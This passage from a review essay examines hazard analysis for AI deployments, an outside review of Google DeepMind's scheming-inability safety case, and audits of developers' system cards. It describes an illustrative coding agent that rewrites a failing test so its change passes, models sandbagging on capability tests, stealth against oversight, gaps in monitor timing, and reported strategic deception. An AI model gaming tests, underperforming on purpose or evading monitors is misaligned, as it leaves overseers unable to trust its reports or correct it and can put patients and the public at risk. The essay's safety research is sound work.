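| Approve a change | An urgent repair to the warnings has to wait | A change that disables some warnings goes live | The reviewer approves before the tests finish | Not applicable |
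| Roll back a change | A faulty change stays live | A working repair disappears | Pharmacists have already sent out dangerous orders | Only some of the servers return to the old version |

Finally, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe how each of these could come about. The reviewer might decide badly despite having the right information, or decide sensibly based on wrong information. A correct command might also never arrive, or might arrive but not have the expected effect.

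The second possibility could arise from a change of units. The software stores doses in milligrams, with a limit of 4,000 for paracetamol. Some medicines come in much smaller doses, so the manager asks the agent to store everything in micrograms, which are a thousand times smaller. The agent converts the limits and most of the doses but overlooks repeat orders made by phone, which reach the software through an older program that still uses milligrams.

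One of the existing tests enters a phone order for 5,000 milligrams and checks that the software gives a warning. After the change, the software compares 5,000 with a limit of 4,000,000 and gives no warning, so the test fails. The agent concludes that the test is out of date because it uses the old unit. It changes the 5,000 to 5,000,000, and the test passes. The reviewer reads that the agent has "converted all doses and tests to micrograms", sees that every test passes and approves the change. But phone orders are still entered in milligrams, so the next patient who orders too much paracetamol by phone gets it without a warning.

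The agent made a mistake that a human programmer could also make. The check ran every test correctly and the reviewer followed the procedure, but the mistake still reached patients because the agent could rewrite the test meant to catch it, and the reviewer relied on that test. An engineer using FMEA would probably have listed "agent writes faulty code" and "reviewer misses a fault", but might have scored the second as unlikely, assuming the check would catch most faults first.

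A rollback might not solve the problem either. The database now contains doses in micrograms, so the old software would read a 500-milligram dose as 500,000 milligrams and warn pharmacists about nearly every order. They might then start ignoring the warnings.

Carlucci and colleagues write their constraints in three layers, which suit the pharmacy well. The first is for preventing the accident, and here the pharmacy could forbid the agent to edit existing tests. The second is for noticing it, and the pharmacy could set an alert for a sudden fall in daily warnings. The third is for limiting the damage, and the pharmacy could record every order that each version of the software handled, so that staff know which patients to call.

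A capability evaluation would not have shown that these measures were needed. If the agent solves 97% of a set of coding problems, the pharmacy learns roughly how often it makes mistakes, but not who can edit the tests. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but the reviewer might also trust it more. Hazard analysis is partly a way to find out what to evaluate. Once the analyst has found this problem, a developer can measure how often the agent rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the code.

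### Codex and the practitioners

Well before the current debate, OpenAI carried out a hazard analysis of Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, included some hazard analysis, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the full method. Khlaaf did the work while at OpenAI, with co-authors who were OpenAI staff, and later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's critique of AI developers.

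"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" uses a more traditional method than STPA. It rates each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and the two ratings together determine who can accept the risk. Nobody knew how a model like Codex would fail, so the researchers had to test its capabilities before they could estimate the probabilities. The tests showed, for example, that Codex struggled once a task involved four or more related variables.

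One hazard identified in an analysis of OpenAI's Codex was that a programmer with a bug in her code would get more bugs from the model, because it tends to continue in the style of what it is given. The analysts rated this hazard 2B, or "unacceptable", which required OpenAI to stop and fix it. They expected security scanning, extra training and better documentation to lower the rating to 2C, which senior management could choose to accept. They also worried that programmers would trust Codex too much and stop checking its work, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel".

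Khlaaf and colleagues published about 20 of the more pressing hazards and gave no total. They reported no independent check of the list, and they acknowledged that it was still unknown how much each safeguard would reduce the risk. Some of the ratings look doubtful. They rated the use of Codex to build aerospace or weapons systems catastrophic but improbable (1E), because the model could write only small pieces of code. Limits on use were supposed to lower the severity, changing the rating to 3E. But those limits would make such a system harder to build, not less deadly once built, so they should have lowered the probability instead. The change also made no practical difference, since management could accept either rating after a review.

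This analysis still covered far more than a test for dangerous abilities would have, including legal liability, job losses and a misleading user interface. Each worked example came with a safeguard and a way to verify it. OpenAI could also have updated the analysis as its models improved, and Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk from safety-critical uses might grow.

Other companies were less systematic. Between June and August 2022, Rismani interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees described a mix of brainstorming, literature reviews and statistical tests. At some companies, product teams could choose whether to have an ethics review. One product manager didn't know whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative.

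Rismani then introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each, and asked participants how they would apply the methods to a system they had assessed. They liked the structure of both methods but thought engineers wouldn't use either until their companies changed their incentives, which rewarded publishing papers and launching products. One participant said the processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

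This study shows whether practitioners found the methods appealing, but it doesn't test whether the methods work. None of the 30 participants was an expert in safety engineering, and they had about ten minutes to discuss each method. Nobody completed an analysis, so there is no count of hazards found.

### STPA on frontier AI

Mylius, working alone during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied STPA to an imaginary AI company that uses an agent for its own research. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, published four of the hazards and analyzed one of them. He then chose four unsafe control actions and worked out a loss scenario for each. He assumed the company had already identified the 18 hazards by some other means, so his STPA results are the causes he found later in the analysis, not the hazards themselves.

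In one of his scenarios, staff detect a serious problem with the agent but delay shutting it down because the company is rushing to finish its research. They tell themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff don't have the authority to overrule the research managers. No test of the model would reveal this weakness, and the company could fix it before an emergency by deciding who has the final say.

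Mylius compared his findings with a published sketch of a safety case for the same setting and found causes that the sketch left out. But he notes that the sketch was never meant to be complete, and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Several people commented on his work, including John Thomas, co-author of the standard STPA handbook, but nobody tried it on a real system.

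In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues used safety frameworks, system cards and other public documents to describe a typical AI company, then analysed how it would use a coding agent on its own software. Using STPA, they identified six losses, eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and another copy of the model grouped them into about 30 types, such as a reviewer who has grown too trusting or a shutdown command that goes to the wrong copy of the agent.

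The analysis found several problems with timing. In its reconstruction, a person sees a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes the interaction. An agent that completed a change every three minutes could finish ten more before anyone looked at the first. Even if the monitor were perfectly accurate, its alert could come too late.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, one of which checks an organisation's written plans for missing responsibilities. With it, they found about 50 gaps. For example, the public documents described an ability to pause or restrict a model without naming who would do it, although they did name someone who could expand a model's use before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may have assigned these jobs internally without publishing it, so the gaps are in the public record.

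The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident even though every control works as designed. It identified four such patterns. Reviewers may read an agent's explanation before its code and end up confirming the explanation. The agent's own code and tests may gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work. Controls may all loosen together as staff get busier. A new model may arrive overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Two other patterns were dropped, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality management.

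Carlucci and colleagues say that the STPA scenarios were independently verified, but they confirmed none of the problems in practice and had no data from inside a company. They also declined to rank the hazards, since any ranking based on public documents would have looked more precise than it was. Their conclusion that model tests would have missed these findings is convincing, but it follows almost directly from the choice of subject, because analysts who study the organisation around a model will find problems in the organisation. It is harder to determine how many of those problems are real and serious.

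The best evidence on whether hazard analysis can prevent incidents comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working only part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. Google would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known beforehand about the defects they found. None of the AI trials offers a comparison with real incidents. But engineers can more easily see which defects mattered once the incidents have happened.

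Other researchers are adapting the method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides AI-related prompts to help analysts find causes, and demonstrates them on an imagined intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. It covers a simple arrangement with a controller and a controlled process, and leaves systems with many interacting agents for later work. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps for systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose control decisions come from a neural network rather than hand-written code.

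### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Like Greenblatt, Leveson objects to safety cases because of how writing them affects the writers. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias. She thinks analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

An engineer at the pharmacy who has to show that the dose warnings still work after the change to micrograms would point to 400 tests that passed. An equally honest and skilled engineer who has to find a way for a patient to get an overdose without a warning would probably try the website, then the app, and then the phone. The second engineer is much more likely to find the older program.

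Supporters of safety cases reply that a case can include challenges to its own argument. Bloomfield and Rushby call the assurance case "an instrument for wider challenge", and engineers can record doubts in it as defeaters. Mylius shows how to build a case directly from an STPA, so that engineers do the hazard analysis before they write the argument. The top claim, that the system is safe to use, breaks down into claims that each loss won't happen. Those break down into claims about hazards, then about control actions and the ways they could be unsafe, and finally about loss scenarios, each with evidence that the company has dealt with it.

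This is a good answer to the complaint about the format. If the pharmacy's case had to address the scenario "the agent rewrites a test", citing the 400 tests would not be enough. But the format doesn't ensure a thorough search for doubts. A team that wants to launch its product can list only doubts it already knows how to answer.

Leveson's approach has a similar weakness, because an analyst who works for the developer can stop searching once the findings become inconvenient. The pharmacy should probably give the search to someone who loses nothing by finding a fault. Outside reviewers can do this job, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case (the subject of the next section) did when they drew up their own risk pathways. Besides the hazard analysis, the pharmacy would still need a safety case to justify using the software.

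### What the analysts leave out

The results of a hazard analysis depend heavily on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make the analysts' judgements easy to inspect but don't remove them.

The two main STPA trials both concern an agent that works inside an AI company. Mylius lists 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues list eight, but this doesn't make his analysis more thorough, because the hazards differ in breadth. One of his is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, while one of theirs is that the safeguards don't match the model's abilities, a hazard broad enough to cover dozens of narrower problems. A company could double the number of hazards it lists by splitting each one in two, so regulators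 shouldn't treat the number as a measure of quality.

The choice of losses matters more. Both trials define losses from the company's point of view, so their lists include reputation and revenue but not the death of a member of the public. Carlucci and colleagues did this to keep the analysis manageable, and note that society has larger losses of its own. Mylius says a full analysis might include other stakeholders. But a company that used either list unchanged could carry out all four steps correctly and never consider a danger that falls entirely on outsiders. Some of the people Rismani interviewed raised the same issue, asking how far they should protect the company and how far its users or society.

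Nobody can prove that an analysis is complete, either. The four types of unsafe control action help an analyst check every command in the diagram, but not the commands she left out. If the pharmacy's analyst didn't know about the older program for phone orders, she would have no reason to ask what unit it used.

Language models can draft hundreds of scenarios with little effort, which might help with coverage. They also have their own blind spots, and Carlucci and colleagues warn readers to treat the results as candidates rather than a full list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and identifies hazards in the tool itself, including unlogged model calls and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An engineer who relies on the tool needs to know about these hazards, since an omission in a hazard analysis can carry over into the safety case.

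### Analysing a model that has no fixed use

A general-purpose model poses a more basic problem, because its developer doesn't know what each customer will use it for. Several of the people Rismani interviewed doubted that either FMEA or STPA would work on such a model. Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers rarely specify exactly what their systems are for.

The usual reply is to analyse a deployment rather than a model. The pharmacy's coding agent may run on a model that can also write poetry, but the analyst only has to consider what the agent can do to the pharmacy's software. Mylius takes this approach, as do Carlucci and colleagues. Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude that the companies that build applications with a general-purpose model must do the hazard analysis, and they ask which general claims about the model would help those companies most.

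The developer could help the pharmacy by stating how often the agent changes existing tests without being asked. It could measure this once and tell every customer. It could also announce each new version of the model in advance, because an update might immediately make the pharmacy's analysis out of date.

The reply works well when someone is in charge of the deployment. A chatbot open to the public is a harder case, since its users decide what to do with it, but its developer still controls the service they use to reach it. Khlaaf and colleagues analysed the programming interface through which OpenAI offered Codex, so they could consider limits on use, filters and monitoring for unusual activity, though they couldn't list everything that people would build with it. A developer gives up even these controls if it releases a model for anyone to download.

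Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a systematic and open assessment of hazards across a wide range of possible applications. Such a study could find dangers that many deployments share, such as reviewers who trust an agent's explanations too easily. It would miss local details like a pharmacy's old phone-order program, so each company would have to do part of the work itself, and a small business that buys access to a model may have nobody who knows how to do it.

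## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. About a year later, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument claim by claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found important gaps in the safety case as a justification for deploying a model, but thought it was better than most of what AI developers publish.

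This safety case was about a real model, while many of those the York researchers criticised were sketches or templates. The closest earlier work the reviewers knew of was by METR, a group that tests AI models, which had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with more help from the developer.

### Assurance 2.0

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2021. A safety case still consists of claims, arguments and evidence, but the people writing it have to justify each step more fully. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

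Every step in the argument should rest on a theory, a self-contained account of an assurance method and the conditions under which it works. For example, the invented hospital's trial with planted errors relied on the unwritten theory that such trials work as long as the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could in principle build much of a safety case from a library of such theories.

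Reviewers then look for defeaters at every step, which the authors must refute or accept as residual risk.

Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation measures to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. These compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A simple one is the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

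Suppose a developer claims that a model is bad at deception, and the model fails a test of deception. (The numbers here are invented.) A model that was bad at deception would fail the test 95% of the time, and one that was good at it would fail 19% of the time. Failure is therefore 5 times as likely if the claim is true (0.95 ÷ 0.19 = 5). Someone who started with even odds on the claim should now give it odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

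But the test may also require long-term planning, and the model may plan badly. Then even a good deceiver might fail 76% of the time. The ratio drops to 1.25 and the probability to 56%, although the model's score is the same. If a good deceiver would fail on purpose 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the test provides no evidence either way.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's case depends on two abilities. Situational awareness, as the company defines it in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which a model is deployed. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

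- Claim: The model could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it was misaligned.
  - Claim 1: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - Evidence: Published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats.
  - Claim 2: The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
    - Evidence: Five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

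If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it, so the logic is valid. This is an inability argument, and its advantage is that DeepMind doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals.

DeepMind considered three ways a scheming model might do damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and leading people into bad decisions. It based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary supervision has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for, so an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill.

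The stealth tests were meant to measure whether a model can pursue a forbidden goal without raising suspicion. The situational awareness tests were meant to measure whether it can reason about itself and its surroundings and act on its conclusions. Based on the results, DeepMind called the model "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming.

Barrett and colleagues praised the clear structure of this argument and called the tests thoughtful. They commended DeepMind for publishing the tests and for listing many of the doubts about its own case. They also said the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

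### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers had only public documents to work from.

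Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't adopt one another's opinions. Two of them then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument before criticising the other's findings. Others mapped the ways the model could cause harm, looked for counter-examples and weighed the test results. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy.

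### What the claim covers

DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another 2025 paper, its researchers described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". Human extinction would count and a self-driving car crash would not, but they left the exact threshold between the two to society.

DeepMind can say which harms its safety case covers and still leave society to decide how much harm to tolerate. Khlaaf and West would agree that society should make that decision. Nobody can check whether a model could cause severe harm without knowing what counts as severe, which could be anything from a billion dollars in losses to a billion deaths. So the reviewers used their own definition, based on a New York law and a British government scale: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

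The headline claim, that the model could not cause severe harm at all, is also much broader than DeepMind's argument for it, which is about severe harm *through scheming*. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had done this on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

The reviewers also couldn't tell exactly what "the model" meant. It might be the language model alone, or the language model together with its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors. They drew a diagram of a typical system with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. That is a slight exaggeration, because by the reviewers' own account DeepMind ran the model as an agent that could act on a computer. But most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, so they couldn't show what a model might learn from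 memory that builds up over weeks.

This matters because the rest of the system can supply abilities that the model lacks. For example, a model may be too weak to work out which of its actions the company monitors, but it doesn't need to if an engineer has pasted the monitoring rules into its instructions. The software around a model can also chain together many steps that each look innocent, so the model may need less stealth.

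DeepMind said its case applied to "internal deployment" without explaining who would use the model or for what. The term might mean use by a few research teams or by Google's 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android and Chrome, which have billions of users.

The case was supposed to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months. But DeepMind is trying to make its models better at planning and understanding people, skills that a scheming model would also use. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what observation would invalidate the case, instead of just giving a date.

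### Hazards and criticality

DeepMind published no hazard log, numerical limits on risk or estimate of the residual risk. The reviewers thought the three types of sabotage DeepMind identified were a useful start, but found no sign that it had used a recognised method to look for others. DeepMind may have such documents internally.

Google DeepMind also published no criticality analysis, which engineers use to decide how rigorous a safety case must be. Carmakers consider how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether anyone could still prevent it once something has gone wrong. The reviewers did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and got a high rating, because the harm was severe by definition, the exposure was substantial, and people can't easily control a scheme they can't see. The rating doesn't depend on how likely the model is to scheme, just as carmakers rate a brake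 failure by its consequences before asking how often brakes fail.

In reaching this rating, the reviewers drew on four routes to severe harm that they had already worked out:

- A misaligned model quietly weakens the company's safety systems, and a more capable successor takes advantage.
- Staff rely on AI so much that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to control them.
- A misaligned model causes the harm directly.
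- An employee makes a mistake, such as giving an agent far too much access.

The second and fourth routes require neither of the abilities DeepMind tested for. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change settings on software close to Google's live systems. The agent's summary sounds plausible, the automated checks pass and a reviewer approves the change. The new settings then cause a chain of failures under normal traffic, and payment processors, airlines and hospitals lose their cloud service.

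This scenario contradicts DeepMind's main claim, but not the rest of its text, because the agent isn't scheming. DeepMind could answer much of the review by adding "by scheming" to that claim. The narrower claim would be easier to defend, but managers would then need a different argument about accidents. The change also wouldn't fix the problems with the stealth requirement and the tests.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

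The stealth requirement depends on DeepMind's premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with the comparison to employees. They offered two counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues estimate that it caused at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change got past ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it.

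Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage met the threshold, and it refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, because the wording doesn't mention intent.

But DeepMind's argument is about a model that causes harm deliberately, and the CrowdStrike outage was an accident. An accident shows only that *some* harmful changes get through. A saboteur has to find one that will, and may also need to avoid suspicion afterwards to try again. On the other hand, a saboteur could copy an honest mistake and, if caught, claim it was an accident. If one bad update can cost billions, a model might need only enough skill to write an update like that.

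How much the example weakens DeepMind's safety case therefore depends on what "severe harm" means. If it means a billion dollars in damage, a model could probably cause it with much less stealth than the best humans are capable of. If it means taking over the company, one bad update wouldn't be enough, and the requirement looks more reasonable.

The reviewers mention the French bank Société Générale only in passing, but it is a better example than either of the others because the harm involved deliberate concealment. A trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid enormous unauthorised bets from his supervisors, and the bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the rare people with enough skill to do this.

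The comparison to employees has another problem. Few employees sabotage their employers, but this may be because few want to. If so, we can learn little from their record about how well supervision would stop a worker who wanted to, and the argument is about a model that has sabotage as a goal.

The reviewers were less critical of the claim that a model needs situational awareness to scheme. They accepted that awareness matters, but the research DeepMind cited as "expert consensus" doesn't establish how much a model needs. One of the cited papers also describes ways AI systems can go wrong without situational awareness.

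### How much the tests support the claim

Two of the reviewers weighed DeepMind's test results with confirmation measures. They sorted their judgements into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Ability | The model doesn't reliably show it in DeepMind's tests | The model lacks it in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
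| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

DeepMind's case depends on the claims in the right-hand column. According to the reviewers, only two of the five stealth tests gave the case much support. A model could fail one of the others because it plans badly.

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one idea, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each test the model fails has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it doubles the odds that the model lacks awareness. Failing eleven independent tests would multiply the odds by 2^11, or 2,048, and someone who started with even odds would end up over 99.9% sure. Failing three would multiply the odds by only 8 and leave that person 89% sure.

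The reviewers published no likelihood ratios because they thought that any numbers would be too subjective, that the tests overlapped too much, and that the real dispute was over whether the results carry over to real use. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they said that its outputs were "not directly useful". Other reviewers might well put the same evidence in different categories. The tests supported claims about the tests better than claims about real use, as almost any tests would. A manager would also want to know how weak the "weak" evidence is, but the review can't be used to determine that.

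The reviewers also objected to the word "or" in Claim 2, and wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both stealth and awareness. Showing that it lacks one is enough if Claim 1 is true, but showing that it lacks both protects against Claim 1 being false. Suppose DeepMind is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness (again, invented figures). If the two judgements are independent, DeepMind can be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one, but only 64% sure that it lacks both. The 96% is also too high, because a model that deliberately failed one set of tests would probably fail the other.

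### The defeaters and counter-cases

The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised. For example, DeepMind had pointed out that a model might write code too advanced for people to follow or act too fast for them to intervene, and that a company might save money by supervising AI less closely than it supervises staff. DeepMind said these doubts were important but its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers complained that DeepMind neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

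They also found several breaches of the rules of Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. Some are mostly about format, but others reveal real gaps. For example, the safety case gives no argument for why the test results support the claims above them. The York researchers had found the same fault in a different safety case.

The reviewers then combined their strongest doubts into three counter-cases. In each, they argue only that DeepMind hadn't shown Gemini 2.5 Pro to be incapable of causing severe harm, so all three could be right even if the model was harmless.

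**The tests.** This counter-case has six objections to the test evidence, and the reviewers say any one of them would be enough if it were strong. The best is that a model with situational awareness might realise it was being tested for it and fail on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing in the safety case to rule it out.

Google DeepMind did more for its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. It searched the model's test records for sandbagging, both automatically and by hand, and found none, although in some records the model clearly recognised that its surroundings were artificial. This helps, but the search could miss sandbagging by a model that never writes down what it is doing.

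The reviewers also say that systems like this typically need a failure rate of about one in a billion, which nobody can establish through testing. That standard is too strict, since even aviation doesn't apply it to software.

**Human oversight.** DeepMind assumed that people would supervise AI at least as well as they supervise employees, but didn't say who would check the model's work, how fast they could step in or who could switch the model off. The reviewers doubted the assumption because an AI system can produce more work than people have time to check, and thousands of copies can share the same flaw. Supervisors also get tired and come to trust a system that usually works. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. AI may also write some of the monitoring software, in which case the oversight would not be independent of the AI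 it oversees.

This is probably the most damaging counter-case, because DeepMind measured how stealthy its models can be but not how good the supervision is. The better the supervision, the more stealth a model needs. An inability argument that relies on supervision is partly a control argument, so it also needs evidence that the supervision works.

DeepMind relied almost entirely on product assurance, meaning tests of the finished model. The reviewers point out that such tests don't show whether later updates change the model, whether the testing software is sound, whether managers would resist commercial pressure, or whether the safety staff are competent. Other industries require evidence on these points. But this counter-case would apply to nearly any AI developer, and it gives no reason to think that DeepMind's test results were wrong.

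### Whether DeepMind relied on the case

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant the safety case to support a decision to deploy or only as research. They judged it by the standard for a document that supports deployment. If it was only research, many of their complaints are much weaker, since a research paper doesn't need a hazard log.

DeepMind cited the case in June 2025 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the public summary of the model. That September, version 3.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its capability levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. This suggests that the case had no formal role in the decision to accept it.

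But the company did use the inability argument to set aside a worrying result about how Gemini 3 Pro behaves. In November 2025 it reported that the model had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Outside testers had also found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

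Other tests suggest that this will keep happening. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the software running the scenarios was set to provoke them. It also found more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. If models sometimes behave badly, a developer has to rely more on the claim that they can't do much damage.

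The argument gained a formal role on 17 April 2026, days before the review came out, when Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). This version adds a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, and a model that reaches it must undergo regular assessments of misalignment risk. A model below every level in the framework counts as an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm.

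The reviewers cite only version 3.0. The change makes their criticism of the tests more important, because tests like these now help determine whether a model is examined more closely. Google DeepMind requires a safety case only for models that reach a higher, "critical" level, so it could clear a model because it lacks the relevant abilities, without writing a safety case. However, it sets the new level at the ability to get around *basic* oversight, which sounds easier to reach than top human-level stealth. The reviewers had suggested lowering the requirement.

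Outsiders may also have less to review in future. Zvi complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that DeepMind ran its framework tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a quick summary.

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review. The reviewers don't report any comments from the company on their draft.

### How far to trust the review

Robin Bloomfield, one of the six reviewers, co-created Assurance 2.0. He also co-wrote both the guidance that the team used to check the notation and the papers that the review cites to argue that testing isn't enough. Most of the criticisms are easy to check against DeepMind's argument, and his involvement doesn't make any of them wrong. But the review is weak evidence that the method works, because someone with a stake in the method helped to apply it and no second team repeated the work.

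The reviewers say the method brought important concerns to light, but that many of these were already evident when they first read the case on their own. Having studied the method the week before may have helped them, but they noticed that the people with the most experience of AI and safety assurance spotted problems most easily. Experienced engineers with no special method might have found most of the same faults.

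The review also contains some slips. In one appendix, the reviewers write that DeepMind requires top human-level situational awareness, when it requires only a basic level. They describe two of the stealth tests as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one place and as weak evidence against it in another. They also admit that they ran out of time to examine some of their early doubts, including one about DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or can't, with nothing in between.

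### What reviewers need from developers

The reviewers finish by advising developers to state in each safety case which decision it supports, which version of the model it covers and what evidence would overturn it. Developers should also explain how they chose their pass marks and what they did about sandbagging. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. Ideally those reviewers would also run the tests themselves and watch the monitoring in operation.

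They also want the author to be the company rather than named employees. The company is responsible for releasing the model, and people find it easier to criticise an organisation's document than a colleague's.

Closer contact with DeepMind would have saved the team a lot of work. They noticed very early that the company hadn't described the system or published a full analysis of how it could cause harm. If they had been working with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case then and asked for both. Instead they spent much of their time producing their own versions.

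The review took four person-months of work and produced only one round of comments, and the reviewers don't know whether anyone could do the job much faster. DeepMind's safety case was meant to last about four months and the review took three months, so a team that started on the day of publication would have finished about a month before the case expired.

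## Audits of what developers publish about their models

Few frontier models come with a safety case like Google DeepMind's, so outsiders usually have only a system card. Several researchers have audited these cards and companies' safety frameworks by checking whether the text supports its conclusions. Most people who audit these documents are AI researchers, governance specialists or independent writers, but safety engineers have also examined individual models. For example, Khlaaf analysed Codex, and Bloomfield helped review DeepMind's case.

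Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards work as safety cases because companies use them to justify releasing models, though companies rarely call them that. Samadi read three OpenAI cards (GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1), two Anthropic cards, two Google DeepMind documents on Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's report on its model Muse Spark, and checked whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from what the model can do, through the threshold and the safeguards, to the remaining risk and the decision to release.

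Meta did fairly well on this test. It reported that Muse Spark's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in the high-risk category before safeguards, then argued that the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. Readers can therefore see how much of the model's risk the safeguards are supposed to remove. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall because persuasion, its worst category, was medium. Samadi worries that readers will remember a label like this and forget the tests and thresholds behind it. These are one person's judgements, made without a scoring system, so another reader might rank the documents differently.

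### Strong results without an explanation

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a more specific complaint in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. He looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous capabilities. The results often looked strong, yet the companies concluded that their models were not too dangerous and usually didn't explain why. His examples from biology were:

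| Model | What the company concluded | What it reported | What it didn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | On the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but not there yet | Near the top of the scale on one test; equal to or better than experts on three others | Why such scores don't already show a high risk |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Doesn't consistently get people through the key bottlenecks | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How people would score, or what score would be dangerous |
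| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Doesn't need the stronger safeguards | Many scores, often with "thresholds" | What most of the thresholds mean, and which tests decide the matter |

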